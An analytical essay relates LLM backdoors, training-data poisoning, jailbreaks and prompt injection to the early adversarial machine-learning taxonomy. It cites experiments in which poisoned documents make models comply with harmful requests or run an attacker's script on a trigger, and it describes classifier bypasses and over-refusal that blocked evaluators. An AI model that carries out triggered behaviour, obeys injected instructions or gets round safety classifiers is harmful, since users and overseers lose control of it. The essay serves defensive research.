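A backdoor is hidden behavior, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how an attacker can plant one. The fine-tuning data in one experiment included 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In 90 of these (2%), the researchers added a fixed phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. This was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase, while it still refused almost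 all others.

Planting a backdoor through training data is a causative attack, and the 2010 game describes it well. The attacker's training procedure, A_T, adds examples that link the trigger to the behavior, and the evaluation procedure, A_E, later puts the trigger into an input. The attacker already knows the trigger, so A_E requires no probing.

Barreno and colleagues never mention triggers in their verbal definitions, but two attacks from the period come close. In Nelson's pseudospam attack, a filter learned to trust certain headers, which then worked as a trigger by letting later spam through. The red herring attack on worm signatures worked the opposite way, since the worm escaped detection once it dropped the strings its early copies had carried.

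Some backdoors require the attacker to act only during training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small agents that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. They poisoned the training documents so that the agents would download and run a script from the attacker's server when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the company name Anthropic. A company's employees type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger. This path trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

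### Where a backdoor falls on the other axes

A backdoor's place on the specificity axis depends on which inputs are counted. In the game's cost function, the weight w(x) would be 1 for every input that contains the trigger and 0 for all others. That looks indiscriminate, since the attacker can add the trigger to any text. Among the inputs a model receives in ordinary use, however, the backdoor is extremely targeted, because a rare string may never occur in them. The file-path trigger falls in between, as it affects one organization but many of its requests. Hu's agents run one particular command, so the error in their output is specific in Biggio and Roli's sense, whichever inputs set it off.

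A backdoor is a method that can serve different goals, so the type of violation depends on what the attacker plants. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger violates availability, one that runs an attacker's script violates integrity, and one that drops its refusals falls under NIST's category of misuse enablement.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could realistically control. Souly and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs grows with the size of the model.

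They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, this made 72 models.

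Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. The models were meant to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

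With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the share of poisoned examples in the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many of them the model had seen. In the other, the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

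In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining also did not survive post-training, so the experiment did not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished assistant.

### Counts and percentages

The early papers nearly always measured an attacker's strength as the share of the data, whether email or network traffic, that the attacker controlled. A share is the right measure when malicious and genuine data affect the same learned quantity, as when attack points and normal points both affect the position of a mean. It does not suit a backdoor with a rare trigger, because no genuine document teaches the model how to respond to the trigger.

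SpamBayes already behaved this way. Ten attack emails raise the score of a word the filter has never seen by the same amount, whether it has trained on ten thousand other messages or ten million. A neural network does not keep a separate score for each word, so this is only an analogy.

Kearns and Li's limit does not conflict with the new result either, because it concerns errors on genuine inputs. For an error rate of one in a million, the limit is about one corrupted example in a million, but a trigger that never occurs in genuine inputs causes no such errors.

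Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation from a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a single artificial neuron, trained on random data in which a share π of one class carries a trigger of strength α and a false label. They calculated how strong the trigger must be for the attack to succeed:

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(linear model)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(model that learns features)}$$

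If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the model that learns features. The linear model responds only to the shift in the average of the poisoned examples, whereas the other can develop a detector for the trigger. Because the theory deals with the share of examples that are poisoned, it explains why a small share can be enough but not why the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant.

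For damage to a model's general quality, the percentage remains the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on data with different poisoned shares ε and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

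The constants C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This matters for protests such as Poison Fountain, which Futurism reported on in January 2026. Its organizers want AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted data that will sabotage the companies' models. That is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability, and 250 documents would not be enough for it to succeed.

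A smaller percentage of poisoned data can also have a stronger effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Every prompt stated that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterward, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% with the grading-script prompt and did not change without it.

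The proposed explanation is that if the trigger appears in every example, the model tends to associate the bad behavior with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task breaks that association, so the model links the behavior to the trigger instead. The effect appeared in small models and specially constructed datasets. But it reveals a gap in defenses that examine suspect data in isolation, since the poisoned examples were almost harmless until the clean ones were added.

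### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Clean data can undo poisoning, as it did in the hypersphere detector. Evidence is mixed on whether post-training on clean data does the same for language models.

Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean examples. The same fine-tuning left 7.4 of 18.6 points in a model with 65 million parameters, so larger models lost more of the effect.

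Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put their agents through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. With the file-path trigger, the agents ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on the following shares of prompts:

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning or after it | Share of prompts |
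|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | After | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | After | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | Before | 91.3% |
| 4 billion | After | 92.7% |

An agent that runs the command in 8% of independent attempts has about a 93% chance of running it at least once in 32, so counting 32 attempts makes the attack look more effective than it is on a single attempt. The 32-attempt rate is still a fair measure of the danger, because an agent in daily use gets the same kind of request many times.

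The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. The largest model's rate was only 3.2% when the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. The successful documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software change, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite an imitated response more easily than a learned belief. This could also explain some of the difference from Graf's results, but Graf's poison had no trigger, and everyday examples may counteract a general preference more directly.

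The attack took far more than 250 poisoned documents, since a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

### Why error rates miss a backdoor

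A backdoored model makes hardly any additional mistakes on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on the model that switched to German, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the loss of ordinary accuracy grows with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison reduces accuracy by about a hundredth as much.

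The Berkeley group's RONI defense would miss a backdoor for the same reason it missed most focused attack emails, since its quiz would not contain the trigger. The fault lies in the test data, because the game sums the costs over the inputs the attacker chooses, including those with the trigger. A tester has to guess the trigger to reproduce those inputs.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a particular command, and a monitor can block it or ask a person to confirm it. Filtering the training data would require catching nearly every poisoned document, including those that read like normal prose. Monitoring suits backdoors that end in a recognizable action, but it would do less against a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws into the programs it writes, a case Hu and colleagues left for future work.

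### Changing behavior without touching the training data

The 2010 definition ties causative attacks to control over training data, but an attacker can also alter a model after training. Developers often start from a trained model that someone else has published. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

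More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights to stop the model from refusing requests, according to Harabor, Ye and colleagues in *Ghost Hunt*. Most of these models come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. A user cannot easily tell whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by shifting the models' internal activations in a chosen direction. A general-purpose direction worked no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but a user would not know the trigger.

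In the game, tampering with weights is an extra move after f = H(X), in which the attacker replaces f with another model. A malicious developer also takes over the defender's part. The threat model in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a developer, who can poison up to 100% of the data. Barreno and colleagues doubted that a learner could learn anything useful if an attacker controlled all its training data. But this attacker wants the model to learn well, because otherwise nobody would use it.

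Other attacks do not change the weights. Many systems search a store of documents and add the relevant ones to the model's input before it answers. Agents may also keep a persistent memory of notes from earlier sessions. Hu and colleagues cite research that planted backdoors in both. The model's output depends on the request x and the stored text R, and the attacker changes R. If someone plants a false refund rule in a company's store, every employee who asks about refunds may get the wrong answer.

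Poisoning a language model's document store or memory happens after training, so the taxonomy, read literally, makes it an exploratory attack. But the harm lasts and affects other people's requests, as is typical of causative attacks. Several early detectors, such as the hypersphere detector, also learned by storing data, and adding data to their stores counted as corrupting the training. Treating a poisoned document store or memory as causative is therefore more consistent. A company can delete a false document once it finds it, whereas removing poison from pretraining may mean training the model again from scratch.

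## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in the early taxonomy

Someone who poisons a language model needs access to its training data, its weights or the documents it stores. Many attackers use none of this access and only send input to a finished model. Their attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections, which differ in who the attacker and the victim are.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with making a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who writes something the model will read while it works for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a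 CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction instead of the recruiter's.

Some researchers use "prompt injection" for both kinds of attack. *AgentVisor* (2026) calls an attack "direct" if the attacker is the user and "indirect" if the attacker plants text in a web page or an email. The direct kind is close to a jailbreak, since in both cases the user works against whoever set the system's rules.

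### Influence and specificity

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both exploratory attacks because neither affects training. The threat model in *AgentVisor* rules out changes to the model, its standing instructions and its tools, so the attacker can only influence what the model reads. The main exception is an attack that leaves false notes in an agent's memory, because its effects last as those of a causative attack do.

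*AgentVisor* writes an agent's next action T as a function of three texts:

$$T=\mathcal{A}(I_{\rm sys},\,I_u,\,C)$$

An agent's input combines the operator's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has retrieved so far. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes the request. In a prompt injection, the user's request is honest and the attacker adds text to the retrieved material. The spammer in the Berkeley game writes an entire malicious message, whereas an injected input contains text from both the attacker and the victim.

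Specificity, the taxonomy's distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, applies easily to prompt injection and jailbreaks. A hidden sentence in a CV is aimed at one recruiter, while instructions on a public web page may affect any agent that visits. The most serious jailbreaks are universal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a subject. It is indiscriminate in that it causes many failures at once, which makes it harder to find than a jailbreak for a single question.

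### Refusal as classification

The 2010 definition of an integrity violation assumes a classifier, because the violation occurs through false negatives. A language model generates text instead of assigning labels, but one can treat a refusal as the label "malicious" and an answer as the label "benign". A successful jailbreak is then a false negative, and the refusal of a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is a false positive. NIST avoided the need for this mapping by classifying jailbreaks under a separate attacker goal, misuse enablement.

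The comparison with spam filtering works best when a separate program decides what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system. The company wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, specifying what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then generated many example requests and answers for each kind of content, and Anthropic trained classifiers on them. The technical paper of the same title (2025) describes one classifier that checked requests and another that checked the model's answers as they appeared.

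Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

These are the two error rates the Berkeley group would have asked for, though a fixed set of generated attacks is an easy test. Anthropic also invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favored the attackers in some ways, because an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

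A new version followed in January 2026. It first screens all traffic with a linear probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It also uses a classifier that examines the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues compared successive designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

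| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. A system no better than the one in the top row would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rates also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

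The evidence on false positives is stronger because ordinary traffic is plentiful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over a month of traffic, down from 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the system flagged, which would include any harmful exchanges, so the true false-positive rate may be slightly lower. The added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%.

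### Where to set the threshold

As with a spam filter, the developer can choose to block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones, or the reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. A user who gets past the classifiers with clever phrasing may then reach only material within the margin, and nothing dangerous.

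The margin had drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, since a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Some blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, a middle outcome a little like the "unsure" label in SpamBayes. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

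Anthropic then tightened its cybersecurity classifier in late June and loosened its biology safeguards in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August change cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. These changes involve the old problem of balancing integrity against availability.

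### No agreed true label

The Berkeley game assumes that every input x has a true label and that the learner can get it. This assumption is reasonable for spam, because the recipient knows whether a message is junk, but it is often unreasonable for answers from a language model.

Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Language models write the criteria for each question, and other calls to a language model count how many the answer meets. The experiment needs some such rule, but a different fraction would give a different number of false negatives. The grader can also fail. In the 2025 public test, it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question.

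The label also applies to the whole exchange, because an answer can look harmless until one sees the question. The 2026 classifier therefore reads both, which only requires defining x to include the question and the answer.

A dispute in June 2026 concerned a way Amazon researchers had found past Fable 5's safeguards. Once past them, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both for more than two weeks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the case borderline. It found that much weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration, and described the work as routine defensive security. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding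 requests.

The original answer was a false negative in the sense that the safeguards were supposed to stop it, but probably not if the label means "gives an attacker something new". Anthropic says the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak. It has proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak can become less severe because another company releases a better model, a change that a label attached to the input alone could not reflect.

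The label also depends on who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A request that Fable blocks as too dangerous may be acceptable from a vetted laboratory. The game could account for this by including the requester's identity in x, if the developer can verify it.

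Without true labels, developers measure one classifier against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. With Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones among them, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures exclude conversations that both methods miss. Such conversations must exist, or have existed, because they also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

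If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a method with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 780 harmful conversations and almost 10,000 harmless ones in every million. That many false positives is tolerable if a flag leads to further review, but much less so if it blocks the user.

The same gap affects estimates of how common jailbreaks are. A company can count the attacks it blocks, but it can count successful ones only if something else detects them. Known cases of serious misuse, at least, are not rare. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organizations, and say that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar operations.

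### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection raises the labelling problem in another form. Many older software attacks also disguise instructions as data. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web page field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for a language model, because it predicts the next token from a single sequence. Developers can lower the risk by marking some of the text as data or training the model to prefer its operator's instructions, but the model still has no fixed boundary between instructions and data.

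One could instead train a filter to recognize injected text, which would make the problem resemble spam filtering again. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two such filters, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 businesslike emails in two versions that differed only in a single clause, which asserted authority in one version. The probability that a filter gave a randomly chosen authoritative email a higher score than a neutral one was 0.43 and 0.59 for the two filters, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

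The test is hard because neither version contained the phrases that such filters learn to detect, and an email that asserts authority isn't necessarily an attack. If an email from a manager says to pay an invoice, the user may or may not want the agent to follow that instruction. It depends on who sent the email and what the user has authorized, and neither is in the text. No filter that sees only the email has the information it needs to label it correctly.

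The early definitions also assume one defender, whose assets the classifier protects. A prompt injection involves at least the company that runs the system, the user and the attacker, and their interests differ. If injected instructions in an email make an assistant forward a user's private messages, the user is the one harmed. The model may not have broken any of its developer's content rules, because forwarding email is an ordinary task. A cost function could add up everyone's losses, but someone would first have to decide how to weight each party's losses.

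The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an attack on a coding agent whose actions a safety classifier had to approve. The classifier allowed the agent to start a malicious process, then blocked the agent's command to stop it after the agent noticed the compromise. Formally, these are one false negative and one false positive. The Berkeley game would count the harm from each error separately, although the false positive was so harmful only because of the earlier false negative. A reader pointed out to Willison that the agent had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. Willison agreed and called it more of a "confused environment attack".

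### The confused deputy

Prompt injection can also be described as a confused deputy problem, in which a user tricks a program into misusing permissions that the user lacks. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In Hardy's account, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded statistics. A user without that permission told it to write its output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies the idea to the software frameworks developers use to build agents.

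David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A conventional program can be corrected to check whose authority it is using. If a language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, some risk will always remain, and the designer has to limit the damage. One simple rule is to give a model no more privileges than the author of the text it is processing, so an agent that reads email from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger should not control. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C adds, the task may not suit a language model.

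Researchers don't all draw the category in the same place. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when

$$(s_{\rm user},\,s_{\rm target})\notin R\qquad\text{but}\qquad(s_{\rm agent},\,s_{\rm target})\in R$$

and the agent uses the resource anyway. An employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent that can, and the agent shows it. Here the attacker is an authenticated user of the system. The job applicant is not, so the hidden sentence in the CV falls outside this definition, though it fits David C's looser one.

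One could fairly argue that the Berkeley taxonomy needs no addition to cover the confused deputy, because it is just one way to violate integrity. Barreno and colleagues defined the integrity goal as keeping attackers from reaching the system's assets, and an attacker who gets an agent to open a mailbox has reached one.

The reply is right about the harm but less helpful about the remedy. The taxonomy ties integrity violations to false negatives, which leads people to try to build a better detector. Treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem leads them to ask what the agent is allowed to do, which seems the more promising question when detectors do little better than chance on well-written emails. For jailbreaks, detection is the more natural defense. If the harm lies in the answer itself, there is no permission to take away, but a classifier can block the answer.

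Limiting permissions also has a drawback. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes one approach that processes outside content in a separate context, where it cannot alter the agent's core instructions. This is effective, but it makes it harder for the agent to combine information from different sources, which is often why people use an agent. The review concludes that current defenses reduce the risk of prompt injection without solving it, and warns that the studies use different agents, attacks and criteria for success. Models are improving, and in June 2026 Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It is much less clear how often such attacks succeed outside the laboratory. David C says only that they are regularly reported, and that OWASP, a software security foundation, ranks them first among the attacks that developers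 of language model applications should consider.

### Availability attacks on a finished model

Exploratory attacks on availability hardly existed in 2010, partly because attackers could rarely alter a legitimate user's input. Language models that read outside content remove this obstacle, because the attacker's text becomes part of the victim's input.

An attacker can waste a model's computation by planting text in a source it reads. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the operator pays for every token. Kumar, Roh and colleagues showed in *OverThink* (2025) that such text could make these models reason for far longer while still answering the user's question correctly. The NIST taxonomy classifies these as energy-latency attacks. Because the answers are correct, counting errors won't reveal the attack, so the defender has to monitor cost and delay.

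The other method is to provoke a refusal. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov planted a single document in the collection that a question-answering system searched, which kept the system from answering a chosen question, for instance by making an answer seem unsafe. If the document sits in a permanent store, the attack is arguably causative, but an attack that puts the same text on a web page that an agent visits once is clearly exploratory. This time the violation matches the 2010 definition exactly, because the system turns away a legitimate user's harmless question.

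Stricter safeguards may make it easier for an attacker to block legitimate work. A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks material that only resembles something dangerous, so an attacker doesn't need to plant anything dangerous. Similarly, if an agent stops work whenever it detects a possible injection, anyone who can put a suspicious sentence in front of it can make it stop. A company that relies on the agent to process its invoices would then have to process them by hand.
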